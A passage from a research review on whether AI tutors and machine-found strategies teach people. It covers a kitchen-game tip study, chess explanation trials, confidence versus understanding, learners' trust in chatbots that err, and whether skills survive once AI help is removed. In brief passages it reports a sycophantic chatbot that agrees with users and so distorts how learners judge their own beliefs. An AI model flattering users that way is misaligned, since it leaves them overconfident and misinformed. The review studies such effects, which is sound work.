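| Players | 1,317 | 1,011 |
| Tip chosen by its value | "Chef should never plate" | "Server should cook twice" |
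| Tip chosen by people | "Strategically leave some workers idle" | "Server should cook once" |
| Fewest possible steps | 20 | 34 |
| Average steps in the last round, with the tip chosen by its value | 22.5 | 37.1 |
| Perfect last round, with the tip chosen by its value | 35% | 19% |
| Perfect last round, without a tip | 24% | Under 1% |

In both kitchens, players who received the tip chosen by its value finished significantly faster than every other group. The tip helped most without the chef, where the best plan is counterintuitive. That plan has the server cook two burgers, even though the server cooks very slowly, because the other jobs fall behind if the sous-chef does all the cooking. Players without a tip needed four rounds in the new kitchen to do as well as those with the tip did in their first.

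Comparing the machine's tip with other tips makes this a stronger experiment than comparing it with no advice would have. The tips had the same format and were about equally short, so the difference in performance must come from their content, which counts against the idea that any plausible advice would do. In the kitchen without the chef, players followed the human tip more often than the machine's, presumably because it sounded more sensible, but they did worse with it.

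The simpler program's tip for that kitchen was "Sous-chef should plate twice", and it made players slower than having no tip. The advice was correct, because the sous-chef does plate two burgers in the best plan. But Bastani and colleagues point out that this happens near the end of the game, when it is too late to save much time, and suspect that the tip misled people about what mattered. In the Island Game, explaining a rule seemed to do harm when the rule was too long. The kitchen tip was only four words long, so short explanations can do harm too.

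People who were told that the server should cook twice also began to adopt parts of the best plan that the tip didn't mention, such as having the server chop only once. Bastani and colleagues take this as a sign that players combined the tip with their own experience and learned more than it contained. That may be right, since the pattern grew stronger over several rounds. But some of the change could follow automatically from the tip, because a server who is slowly cooking two burgers has less time to chop, so the sous-chef has to do more of it whether or not the player understands why.

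The study's main weakness as a test of learning is that the researchers never took the tip away to see how players ran the kitchen without it. The results show that people can use a short piece of machine advice and get better at using it with practice, but not that they would keep the benefit once it was gone.

Bastani and colleagues also tried combining several tips in early trials, but people couldn't apply them. Their full description of the best plan for the kitchen without the chef has eight parts. The program was useful largely because it found the one part that people most needed to be told.

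### How much was put into words

The studies used different tasks and scoring, so comparing their results can't show how much each extra word helps. But they clearly differ in what learners had to work out for themselves.

| Study | Strategy in words | Other help | Help during the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brinkmann and colleagues | None | Replays, copying with corrections, practice | None |
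| Schut and colleagues | None | Example positions and lines of moves | None |
| Callaway and colleagues | A brief message after each mistake, but no general rule | Highlighted clicks and waiting | None |
| Bastani and colleagues | One short rule | Practice | The rule |

This evidence supports the practice view fairly well. Callaway and colleagues provide the best evidence, because they compared feedback on planning with feedback on moves, tested people without help and found a large difference a day later. The learners began with the final destinations without being told to. Brinkmann and colleagues add that people can sometimes form their own rule from what they have seen.

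But these results don't show that the words were unnecessary. "Check the destinations first" and "accept early losses" are both short rules that people should also be able to learn if the teaching view is right. To show that practice is better, researchers would have to give another group the rule in a sentence and the same time to practise. The chess ideas are better examples of strategies that are hard to describe, but the evidence from chess is the weakest.

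The kitchen game suggests that a short tip can help a lot when learners can act on it at once. A player who reads "Server should cook twice" knows what to do the next time the server is free. In the early pilots of the network game, a player who had read the strategy still had to find the right path. This difference could explain why written advice helped in one study and not noticeably in the other, but the tasks differ in many other ways that could also explain it.

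Words may be most useful for telling people when a strategy applies. In a follow-up experiment, Callaway and colleagues put trained people in a new environment where starting with the final destinations was neither especially good nor especially bad. The trained people still started there. The researchers take this as evidence that people had learned a concrete way of planning, but not why it worked. They think this problem should be solved before anyone uses such tutors in real life, and suggest adding text that explains why another step would have been better. For the spider game, one sentence might be enough, such as "Check the destinations first when they vary much more than the steps on the way."

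## Whether explanations produce skill or only satisfaction and confidence

Adding a sentence of explanation to a tutor might help people use a strategy, or it might only make the tutor more pleasant. A learner can like the explanation, trust the tutor, believe she understands the strategy, and still choose the wrong move in the next game.

### Confident and wrong

Suppose that 100 people use a tutor, report whether they feel confident about solving a new puzzle, and then try one without help.

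| | Solve it | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Not confident | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Seventy people are confident but only 40 succeed, including 30 of the confident ones. The 40 confident people who fail are the most worrying, because they see no reason to practise more or ask for help. Confidence is also a poor guide to who has learned, since 43% of the confident people succeed compared with 33% of the others.

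Now suppose that the designers change the tutor, and 20 of the people who were confident and failed realize that they don't understand. The number of confident people falls from 70 to 50, and nobody solves more puzzles than before. The success rate is now 60% among confident people (30 of 50) and 20% among the others (10 of 50). People judge their own skill better but are no more skilled, and a survey about confidence would make the new tutor look worse.

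*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) found a similar result when it compared two chatbots that novices used to solve problems, one more sycophantic (inclined to agree with the user) than the other. The researchers scored each belief by the person's confidence in it, counting correct beliefs as positive and wrong ones as negative. The less sycophantic chatbot significantly improved this score without significantly changing the number of correct beliefs. The more sycophantic one did not significantly improve the score.

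### A chess test of empty explanations

In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski and colleagues report a chess experiment that tested whether the content of an explanation matters. Online workers who knew the rules of chess practised on up to ten puzzles, then took a test of up to five more without guidance. Every puzzle required two correct moves and involved either a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, or a pin, in which a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it.

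After a wrong move in practice, everyone saw the recommended move. One group saw only that, a second also got a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third also got an informative one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The researchers wrote these explanations themselves, so the experiment tests whether good explanations help, not whether an AI system can produce them. Everyone had read a page about forks and pins beforehand, so even the group without explanations knew what to look for.

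The researchers scored each attempt with a formula that combines accuracy and speed:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{number of moves} \times \text{number of seconds}}}$$

Someone who finds the two right moves in 32 seconds scores 1/√64 = 0.125, the same as someone who tries eight moves in eight seconds, so quick guessing can score as well as careful thought. To limit this, Shymanski and colleagues excluded attempts that were unfinished, took more than five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes. This removed 3% of the practice attempts but 44% of the test attempts. The remaining test data came from 70 people.

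| | No explanation | Placebic | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the test data | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Average practice score | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Average test score | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Seconds that a perfect solution with this test score would take | 41 | 48 | 30 |

At the end, people rated how satisfied they were with the practice and with the AI agent, and how much its explanations had explained.

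| Hypothesis | Researchers' verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Placebic explanations satisfy people more than no explanations | Not supported | No significant difference in satisfaction with the practice (p = 0.504) or the agent (p = 0.851) |
| Placebic and informative explanations are equally satisfying | Supported | No significant difference on either measure |
| Informative explanations lead to better performance than none | Not supported | Higher test score, but not significantly |
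| Informative explanations lead to better performance than placebic ones | Supported | Significantly higher test score (p = 0.024) |
| People think informative explanations explain more than placebic ones | Not supported | No significant difference (p = 0.213), and the ratings leaned the other way |

People who received informative explanations scored higher on the test, which suggests that content matters, but the evidence is fragile. The analysis appears to treat all 208 test attempts as independent, although each person contributed about three. If scores from the same person correlate at 0.3, the p-value would be about 0.1 instead of 0.024. The exclusions also depended on test performance, which the explanations could have affected, so the remaining groups may not have been comparable.

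The evidence that both kinds of explanation were equally satisfying is also weak. Only 32 people in one group and 35 in the other answered the survey, so the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. If anything, the group without explanations seemed the most satisfied. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that the explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred each time one appeared.

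Compared with seeing only the recommended moves, informative explanations had an effect of 0.019 (0.129 − 0.110) and placebic explanations had an effect of −0.008 (0.102 − 0.110). Neither difference was significant. The experiment therefore gives some reason to think that informative explanations are better than placebic ones, but it doesn't establish that either kind is better or worse than seeing only the moves. To count against the reassurance view, it would also have to show that informative explanations are better than the moves alone.

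The group given placebic (empty) explanations scored highest in practice, significantly above the group given none (p = 0.024), but lowest on the test. The researchers think these explanations made people confident in the agent and in themselves, and that this confidence hurt their performance when they had to play alone. This is plausible, but the survey didn't ask about confidence.

Other evidence also suggests that these players judged their own ability poorly. They had described themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts, but the researchers found no sign that these labels were related to how well they played. Shymanski and colleagues describe the work as unfinished and have started asking players to name the tactic in each test puzzle. This should help show whether players recognize a fork or have just found a good move.

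### Feeling that one has understood

*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared how much people thought they understood with the understanding they could demonstrate. The 85 participants, mostly university students, used a chatbot to learn an academic concept and to solve a puzzle about weighing coins on a balance scale. Neither task involved a machine-generated strategy.

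The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four interfaces. The standard one gave a complete answer, as ChatGPT typically does. The explain-back interface asked people to restate the answer in their own words and then corrected them. The contrastive interface added counterarguments and questions about plausible alternatives, which people could ignore. The guided-hints interface helped people take the next step but withheld the solution unless they pressed a button to see it.

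After each task, participants rated their understanding on a five-point scale and answered an open question. A researcher graded the answers using a marking scheme, out of 3 for the concept and 4 for the puzzle. The table compares the grades with those from standard chat, with p-values corrected for multiple comparisons.

| Interface | Advantage on the concept | Advantage on the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
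| Explain-back | 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.073) | 0.70 (p = 0.097) |
| Contrastive | 0.32 (p = 0.970) | 0.74 (p = 0.080) |
| Guided hints | 0.56 (p = 0.254) | 1.14 (p = 0.002) |

People using standard chat got the lowest grades on both tasks, averaging 1.90 out of 3 on the concept and 1.40 out of 4 on the puzzle. Yet they rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5. The explain-back group rated theirs lower, at 4.32, but earned a higher grade, at 2.36.

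With both measures converted to a scale from 0 to 100, standard chat users rated their understanding at 91 and scored 63, a gap of 28 points. The explain-back group rated theirs at 83 and scored 79, a gap of 4 points. This conversion is crude, because someone who rates their understanding as 5 isn't necessarily predicting full marks. A fairer measure would ask people what grade they expected.

The gap also narrowed partly because of a difference in grades that wasn't significant, and Eleftheriou and colleagues don't appear to report a separate test of the self-ratings. Matching averages don't show that individuals judged themselves well, either. If 40% of a group are confident and 40% succeed, all the confident people could be among those who fail.

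Grades improved significantly only on the puzzle with guided hints. The improvement was large, but it may not be due to the hints alone, because all three alternative interfaces also gave shorter answers than standard chat and offered summaries and quizzes, which standard chat lacked.

Still, having to restate an answer could plausibly reduce overconfidence, because people can easily follow a complete answer and mistake that for being able to produce it. One participant in the explain-back group described scrolling up to compare their own version with the chatbot's. The problem was not apparent from trust ratings, which did not differ significantly between the four interfaces (p = 0.886), although with about 21 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

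Conversation itself may also increase confidence. Corbett (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, studied 375 people who strongly believed a myth about psychology. Some discussed the myth with an AI system, some had a neutral conversation with the system, and some read a textbook-style correction. Discussing the myth reduced belief in it the most at first. But people in both conversation groups reported more engagement and confidence than those who read the correction, even though the neutral conversation wasn't meant to correct anything.

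### Following advice with and without a reason

People can also follow a machine's advice without learning from it. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among 11 products, then showed each person an AI-generated portfolio and let them make changes. Half saw an aggressive portfolio and half a conservative one. In each half, some people also read a short rationale for the recommended mix, while the others saw only the numbers.

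The researchers measured how much of the difference between the two recommendations appeared in people's final choices. For example, the aggressive portfolio had 30% in one very risky product, and the conservative one had 5%. If people who saw these portfolios put an average of 19% and 10% into that product, respectively, then 9 of the 25 percentage points, or 36%, would have appeared in their choices. The actual calculation used all 11 products.

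| | Numbers only | With a rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the difference that passed through | 32% | 41% |

The rationale made no significant difference to whether people followed the advice (p = 0.179). The published standard errors imply a 95% interval from about −4 to 22 percentage points, so a rationale might have no effect or might make people considerably more likely to follow advice. Each of the two portfolios had its own sensible-sounding rationale, so following the advice more closely would not have meant choosing better.

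People also misjudged how their own portfolios compared with the recommended ones. 27% believed that their original portfolio offered a higher expected return at lower risk than the recommended one, but this was true for only 3%. People who wrongly believed this moved about 14% of the way towards the recommended portfolio, compared with 26% for everyone else. Choi and colleagues asked about these beliefs after people had made their final choices, so some participants may have been justifying a decision to ignore the advice.

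Nobody had to plan a second portfolio without the AI's help, so the experiment can't show whether the rationale taught anyone about risk and return.

### When trust is warranted

It makes sense to trust a tutor that is nearly always right. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK classrooms, an AI tutor called LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages for human tutors to review. The researchers found five factual errors, about one in every 720 messages. A pupil who checked every message would spend a lot of time to catch very few mistakes. But error rates can be much higher outside school content, as Hebbar and colleagues found in AI chess commentary.

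Confidence can also be useful if it keeps people practising. Eleftheriou and colleagues worry that students may abandon the explain-back interface because it makes them feel less capable, even if it teaches them more. Some reassurance might therefore produce more skill in the long run.

This defence is reasonable, but it depends on confidence leading people to practise. They might instead decide that they already know enough. Vancore and colleagues suspected that the ALLURE students who barely used the tutorial had done this. Researchers could test this by recording how long learners choose to practise after an encouraging explanation, and whether the extra practice improves their unaided scores.

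A trust questionnaire can't show whether a learner's trust is sensible or excessive, because that depends on whether the tutor is right. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know the learner's own answer before the tutor gives one, whether the tutor's answer is correct, and what the learner does next. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) uses this approach.

| Learner's first answer | AI's suggestion | Learner switches | Learner doesn't switch |
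|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Warranted trust | Under-trust |
| Right | Wrong | Over-trust | Warranted doubt |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | Over-trust | Avoids the AI's error but is still wrong |

If the AI is always right, someone who checks its reasoning and someone who accepts everything will both follow its advice every time. A study has to include AI errors to tell them apart. In this experiment, when suggestions came with text explanations, people with no previous experience of AI switched to wrong suggestions 73.3% of the time. People with experience switched to wrong suggestions 36.9% of the time and to right ones 51.1% of the time, so they were about 14 percentage points more likely to follow the AI when it was right.

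The best format also varied. Bar charts misled experienced people most often, at 59.0%. These results cover only whether people accepted suggestions, so they can't show whether anyone who accepted a wrong explanation would repeat the error later.

### What learners do when the tutor is wrong

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 used tutors that make mistakes, though none taught a strategy found by a machine. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues planted factual errors in a chatbot's answers about introductory statistics. Learners could check the answers in an online textbook or with a search engine, and they earned a small bonus for reporting problems.

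Learners rarely caught the chatbot's errors. *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025) reports that the 177 participants had about a 15% chance of correctly reporting an error. People who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those who didn't. Some learners checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which works poorly for beginners. People who trusted the chatbot less were more likely to report errors correctly. Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors harmed people's belief in their own ability, so unwarranted trust can eventually reduce the confidence that was supposed to keep them practising.

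Other experiments found less harm. Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, randomly assigned 252 people to receive either no feedback or mathematics feedback that was always correct, wrong half the time or always wrong. Even those whose feedback was always wrong improved significantly more than those with no feedback. They also spent more time on the problems and felt more confused. The researchers suggest that people thought harder because they noticed the errors.

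This is possible, but the extra time may have helped by itself. The later test also reused the questions from the first, so it did not require applying the skill to new questions. Only the groups whose feedback was always right or always wrong did significantly better than the group without feedback. Occasional errors may be harder to notice than constant ones, or this pattern could be due to chance.

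The kind of error probably matters as much as how often errors occur. In an earlier experiment (*Math Education with Large Language Models*), Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues found that people learned more from explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers than from seeing only the correct answer, though less than from correct explanations. An arithmetic error can leave the method correct, unlike the apparent reversal of the power flow in the LENS text about circuits.

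Warning people that an AI tutor can be wrong might make its errors less harmful. In *From Intuition to Understanding*, Weijers, Wu and colleagues (2025) told physics students to treat an AI system as a peer that could be wrong up to 40% of the time. Students who discussed their mistakes with it scored 73.2% on a later test, while those who discussed the history of physics scored 62.7%. The researchers found initial evidence that the improvement did not depend on whether the AI was correct. But every student got the warning, so the trial can't show that the warning helped. The students who discussed their mistakes also spent more time thinking about the relevant physics. They rated 91% of their conversations as helpful, probably including some that contained errors.

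Even a mistake that a learner notices may have little effect on trust. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students rated a tutor lower after noticing a mistake, but they usually excused it. One student's AI tutor accepted a description that reversed a condition in the code, and the student blamed this on AI having a poor memory. Students were similarly forgiving when they thought the tutor was human.

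Learners become more discriminating when they find out the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people hold a series of conversations with a chatbot about reasoning questions. The chatbot argued for an answer in each one, and the researchers controlled how often it had been right in earlier conversations.

| | Chatbot had always been right | Chatbot had always been wrong |
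|---|---|---|
| People saw the correct answer after each conversation | Persuaded 67% of the time | Persuaded 21% of the time |
| People didn't see the correct answers | Persuaded 38% of the time | Persuaded 48% of the time |

Without feedback, people did not learn which chatbot to trust. The difference between 38% and 48% was not significant, so it doesn't show that they preferred the bad one. This is encouraging for puzzle tutors because a cube gives learners feedback. They can see when a sequence of turns has left a piece in the wrong place. But they can't tell from the cube that the reason given for a correct move is false, because the move still produces the white cross, and that success seems to confirm the explanation.

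Designers have also tried changing how the chatbot writes. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that shorter answers helped people notice logical errors. People adopted fewer wrong answers when the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on learning were mixed. If the chatbot sounds equally unsure of every answer, learners can't tell which ones to check, and some may stop using it without finding another source.

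To find out whether learners have picked up a false strategy, researchers would need test problems where the false rule and the true one lead to different moves. Suppose a noughts-and-crosses tutor tells some learners that any move that makes a pair will lead to a win. They will still choose correctly on many boards. A useful test would include boards where two moves make a pair but only one forces a win, and would ask learners how sure they are of each choice. Learners who confidently choose the wrong pair have probably learned the tutor's mistake, while those who choose it with little confidence may be guessing.

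## Whether learning survives when the AI's help is removed

Suppose a learner gets twelve practice puzzles, six of which she could solve alone, and a button that shows her the answer whenever she wants it. If she presses it only for the six she can't solve, she probably learns about as much as she would without it. If she also presses it for four that she could have solved, she works out only two puzzles herself instead of six. Her practice score rises to twelve in both cases, even though she learns less in the second.

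Putting an explanation next to the answer might prevent this, but she can take the answer and skip the explanation.

### Explanations with and without the answer

Gajos and Mamykina tested this with questions about food. People saw two meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. The quiz covered eight facts, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat, and three questions depended on each fact. The first question measured what people already knew, the second came with help or feedback, and the third tested what they had learned. The researchers measured learning as the normalized change from the first question to the third, similar to the gains in the ALLURE pilot.

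Every participant tried three conditions, with different facts in each. In the first, people answered and then saw only whether they were right. Because they were choosing between two meals, this also showed them the correct answer, so the condition serves as a self-learning group. In the second, they also saw the relevant fact after answering. In the third, a simulated AI assistant helped them choose, and the researchers changed what it provided between experiments.

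| What the assistant provided | People | Learning with the assistant | Learning with right-or-wrong feedback | Learning with the fact as feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recommendation and an explanation | 251 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| The same, but only after people had made a first choice | 268 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| An explanation and no recommendation | 221 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

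People made better choices while they had any of the three kinds of assistance, but only the explanation without a recommendation taught them significantly more than right-or-wrong feedback. A replication with 270 people supported the same conclusions. We would expect these results if people skip explanations they don't need.

The middle row of the table doesn't fit this account very well. Those people chose a meal, then saw the right answer and the reason for it, and learned nothing extra. People who received the fact as feedback went through almost the same steps and learned a lot, so being given the answer can't fully explain the lack of learning. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may examine feedback on their own answer more carefully than optional advice. People who used the assistant had also been told that it was usually, but not always, right, so when they disagreed with it,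 they couldn't be sure who was wrong.

In all three experiments, adding the fact to the feedback had a clear explanatory effect, which is good evidence for the teaching view. But each explanation stated the fact that the later question tested, and the median person in the first experiment finished the whole task in about six minutes. Remembering that avocados are fatty is much easier than learning when to accept a loss in a game. The assistant was also always right. Gajos and Mamykina never compared explanations with and without a recommendation in the same experiment.

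Removing the recommendation may also help some people more than others. People who said they enjoy demanding thinking learned more from the explanation alone than those who didn't (0.388 against 0.255). The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned with either kind of feedback.

### Better practice, but not always better exams

A larger trial at a Turkish high school found the same gap between practice and learning. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand students chatbots based on GPT-4 for mathematics practice. (The first two authors also worked on the kitchen tips.) In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised, and then everyone took an exam without laptops or books. Each exam problem closely matched a practice problem.

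The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some classes had only their books and notes. Some also had a plain chatbot, similar to ChatGPT. The rest had a chatbot told to give hints but never the full solution. Its instructions also included correct solutions, common mistakes and advice on how to respond to them, all written by teachers. The scores below are out of 100. Those for the chatbot classes combine the average for classes without a chatbot with the estimated effect of each chatbot.

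| | Books and notes | Plain chatbot | Chatbot with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam without help | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, or about 0.19 standard deviations. The chatbot with hints more than doubled practice scores but barely changed exam scores.

That second result is one of the more informative null results in this field, because the trial was large. The published standard error implies a 95% interval from about −2.9 to 2.1 points for the effect of the hints on the exam. The hints raised practice scores by 36 points but, by this estimate, raised exam scores by about two points at most. The classes without a chatbot had no easy advantage, since they had only books and notes to help them when they got stuck.

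The plain chatbot might have done harm because students copied its answers or because it taught them wrong methods. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the working-paper version, reports that when the researchers asked the chatbot for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Its logical errors lowered practice scores on the problems concerned but had no detectable further effect on the matching exam problems, where students who had learned a wrong method should have repeated it. Most students using the plain chatbot also just asked for the answer, which is more direct evidence of copying.

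The chatbot that gave hints instead of answers also had the teachers' solutions, so the trial can't show how much of the difference between the chatbots came from withholding answers. A 2026 model would make far fewer mistakes on these problems, but students could copy its answers just as easily.

Students misjudged how both chatbots affected their learning. Those who used the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less than other students, and those who used the one with hints thought they had done significantly better on the exam.

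The trial of LearnLM in UK classrooms had a better result. It ran in May and June 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools. When a student got the first question on a topic wrong, the platform provided help. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes two stages of random assignment. The platform first randomly assigned each student to prewritten hints or to tutoring by chat. Each time a student in the tutoring group needed help, it randomly assigned that session to a human tutor or to LearnLM. A team of 17 expert tutors checked every message LearnLM drafted, and could edit or replace it before the student saw it. The tutors sent about three-quarters unchanged.

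| Students who answered correctly | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, straight after the help | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one later attempt on the same topic | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| The first question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best test of learning, because students met a new topic before they received any help with it. LearnLM's advantage over prewritten hints was 28 points on the repeated question and 10 on the next topic, so roughly two-thirds of its apparent benefit disappeared when the question changed. The remaining benefit is still worth having. LearnLM's advantage over human tutors is less certain, at 5.5 points with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4.

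LearnLM and its supervisors produced this result together. The trial also compared chat against hints, and no group saw only the right answers, so it doesn't measure the effect of explanations. Each topic built on the one before, so the trial tested transfer to closely related material. The circuit-fault experiment tested transfer to quite different subjects and found no reliable benefit. *StudentBench* (2026) reports equal gains from AI and human tutoring for the GRE, a graduate admissions test, but it had no group that practised alone either.

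### An answer button for chess players

Mathematics students copy answers to problems their teachers can already solve, so the closest evidence about a machine's own choices comes from a 12-week chess trial by Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani, *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025). All 216 players belonged to chess clubs and had trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger, according to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*.

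Everyone played training games against a chess engine set to their level. At important moments, the program told them that there was a best move to find, but didn't show it. After they moved, it either confirmed that they had found the best move or showed it to them with an explanation. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, a description of the software, the only difference between the two groups was that one also had a button that revealed the best move, the idea behind it and a likely continuation.

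The players with the button for AI help did better in training games but worse without help. They improved by 30% over the 12 weeks, while the others improved by 64%, according to one of the researchers in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. Players with the button pressed it about five times per game in the first week and 11 times by the last. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the gap remained in follow-up tests weeks after training ended.

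The button offered more explanations, along with the move, and people learned less, as Gajos and Mamykina's account predicts. This happened even though they had chosen to study chess and knew that the button was bad for them. One player said that using it "won't win me games against humans later on".

Some of the loss came from playing less. Players with the button finished 24% fewer training games, and many said that using it made success feel less rewarding. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, this would have cut a gain of 64% to about 49%. By this rough calculation, the remaining drop to 30% would have come from learning less in each game.

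The researchers also found that the harm came from requests for help on positions that were difficult but within the player's reach. Requests on trivial or hopeless positions made little difference. This evidence is weaker because players chose when to ask for help.

Letting learners decide when to get AI help isn't always harmful. In *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters*, a five-week physics experiment from 2025, on-demand AI help raised the scores of high-achieving students by 0.38 standard deviations. In the chess trial, by contrast, skilled players overused the help button as much as beginners did, though highly motivated players were harmed less. The physics result covers only one subgroup, so it gives only a limited reason to doubt that the chess result holds everywhere.

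Every group in the chess trial had AI help, so the trial shows that revealing moves on demand is worse than not revealing them, but it can't show how much the alerts and explanations helped. The engine's best moves probably included many tactics that a chess coach would recognize, so the players weren't necessarily learning anything that people didn't already know.

### Tests after days or weeks

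Most experiments so far tested people within minutes of getting the AI's help. This is partly because a retention study takes months and, as *StudentBench* points out, the AI tutor may be out of date before the results appear. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* finds far less evidence on lasting transfer than on short-term results.

Existing delayed tests have produced conflicting results on whether AI helps. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay. They randomly assigned students to work with or without access to AI. Students allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on an immediate test without help, and 5.1 points higher on another test about a week later. The published p-value implies a 95% interval of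 roughly 0.6 to 9.6 points for the later result, so the benefit seems to be real but could be small.

Some of the immediate gain may have come from cheating, which was more common among students who had used AI. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for at most a third of that gain.

Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, found the opposite in an experiment with 120 business students in Brazil. The students had two weeks to prepare a presentation about AI, half of them with ChatGPT and half without. In a surprise test 45 days later, those who had used ChatGPT got 57.5% of the questions right and the others got 68.5%.

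Study time may explain much of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes's students spent about the same time on the task with or without AI, but those with AI spent more of it reading. Barcaui's students set their own hours and averaged 3.2 hours of study with ChatGPT and 5.8 without. Adjusting for study time reduced the gap from 11 points to 6.5. Homework is more like Barcaui's study, since students choose how long to work. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of data from ALEKS, an online mathematics program, and found that since ChatGPT appeared, students have worked faster when unsupervised and retained less in later supervised tests. Other things also changed over those years, so this is weaker evidence of cause than a randomized trial.

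Barcaui's test also has problems. Only 85 of the 120 students took it. Each student prepared one topic but the test covered all of them, so many questions were apparently on topics a student had at most heard classmates present. Barcaui also concludes that students forgot faster after using ChatGPT, but did not test them right after the presentations and instead assumed in the forgetting curves that both groups started at 100%.

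Where researchers tested people twice, the groups forgot at similar rates. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that students who had ChatGPT's help scored higher on a programming task (89% against 69%) but 12 points lower on a memory quiz about their work straight afterwards, and 13 points lower after 48 hours. The benefit that Contractor and Reyes found also shrank only slightly in a week. These studies suggest that an immediate test, taken without help, can give a fair idea of who will be ahead some days later. It is a less reliable guide over longer periods. In the Delft programming course, for example, the advantage of animations had disappeared by the final exam.

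How people use AI may matter too. Contractor and Reyes grouped the students who used ChatGPT by whether they mostly asked it to explain things or to do the work. Those who had it do the work wrote much better essays at first (by 0.54 standard deviations), but had no advantage a week later when they wrote alone. Because the students chose how to use ChatGPT, this doesn't show that asking for explanations makes learning last. The two groups' test scores also differed less than their essays. A week later, the estimated benefit to test scores was 0.29 standard deviations for those who asked for explanations and 0.19 for those who had it do the work, and neither was significant.

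None of these delayed tests involved a machine-generated strategy. The evidence on such strategies comes from the planning tutor, whose learners kept their advantage for a day, and to some extent from the chess trial.

### Withholding the answer

Designers can hide the answer, at least until the learner has tried, but they have other options. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), feedback that prompted learners to reflect on how they were learning led them to hand fewer problems to an AI assistant and raised their scores when they later worked without help. Rewarding effort had no significant effect on either. *Beyond Access* (2026) reports that statistics students with a guided chatbot scored 23 points higher on one quiz taken without help than students with no chatbot, and 16 points higher than those with an unrestricted one. This is weak evidence, because the groups had only about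 13 students each, judging by the reported statistics, and the advantage on the final exam was not significant.

A tutor can also withhold answers for too long. When supervisors edited LearnLM's messages, 44% of their edits changed the pace of the conversation, often because LearnLM had kept asking questions for longer than the student could tolerate. One supervisor described students who had the right answer and just wanted to leave.

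The gap must also be small enough for learners to fill. With the meals, they could get from the fact to the answer in one step of reasoning. The gap seems to have been too large for most people who read the written strategy in the early pilots of the network game. A cube tutor that hid all four turns of D', F', R, F would leave a beginner with an even larger gap. Each step has 18 possible turns (six faces, each with two quarter turns and a half turn), so there are 18⁴ = 104,976 possible sequences. But the tutor could show the first three turns, explain that F' knocked a finished piece out of the cross, and ask the learner for the fourth. A learner who has followed the explanation can work out that F puts the piece back. ALLURE's animations currently show the fourth turn too.

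AI tutors for school subjects can draw on help from people who know the material, which may not be available for a new machine strategy that no person has mastered. Teachers wrote the solutions and the lists of common mistakes for the mathematics chatbot. LearnLM received an explanation of the misconception behind each wrong answer, and a person checked what it wrote. For a new strategy, researchers could learn about the mistakes by watching learners, as Ai and colleagues did when a program worked out the rule behind one player's bad move, but the reasons are harder to get.

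The tendency to take an answer without thinking about it probably carries over from school, since it also appeared in the chess trial. The benefit of hiding the answer is less certain to carry over, because the learner then depends more on the explanation. A learner who is shown the right move with a bad reason still makes the right move, but if she gets only the bad reason, she may work out the wrong one. Someone who relied on the LENS text that reversed the flow of power, for instance, could easily choose a poor circuit test. Gajos and Mamykina's assistant never made a mistake, and they say that research is still needed on how well their design copes with errors.

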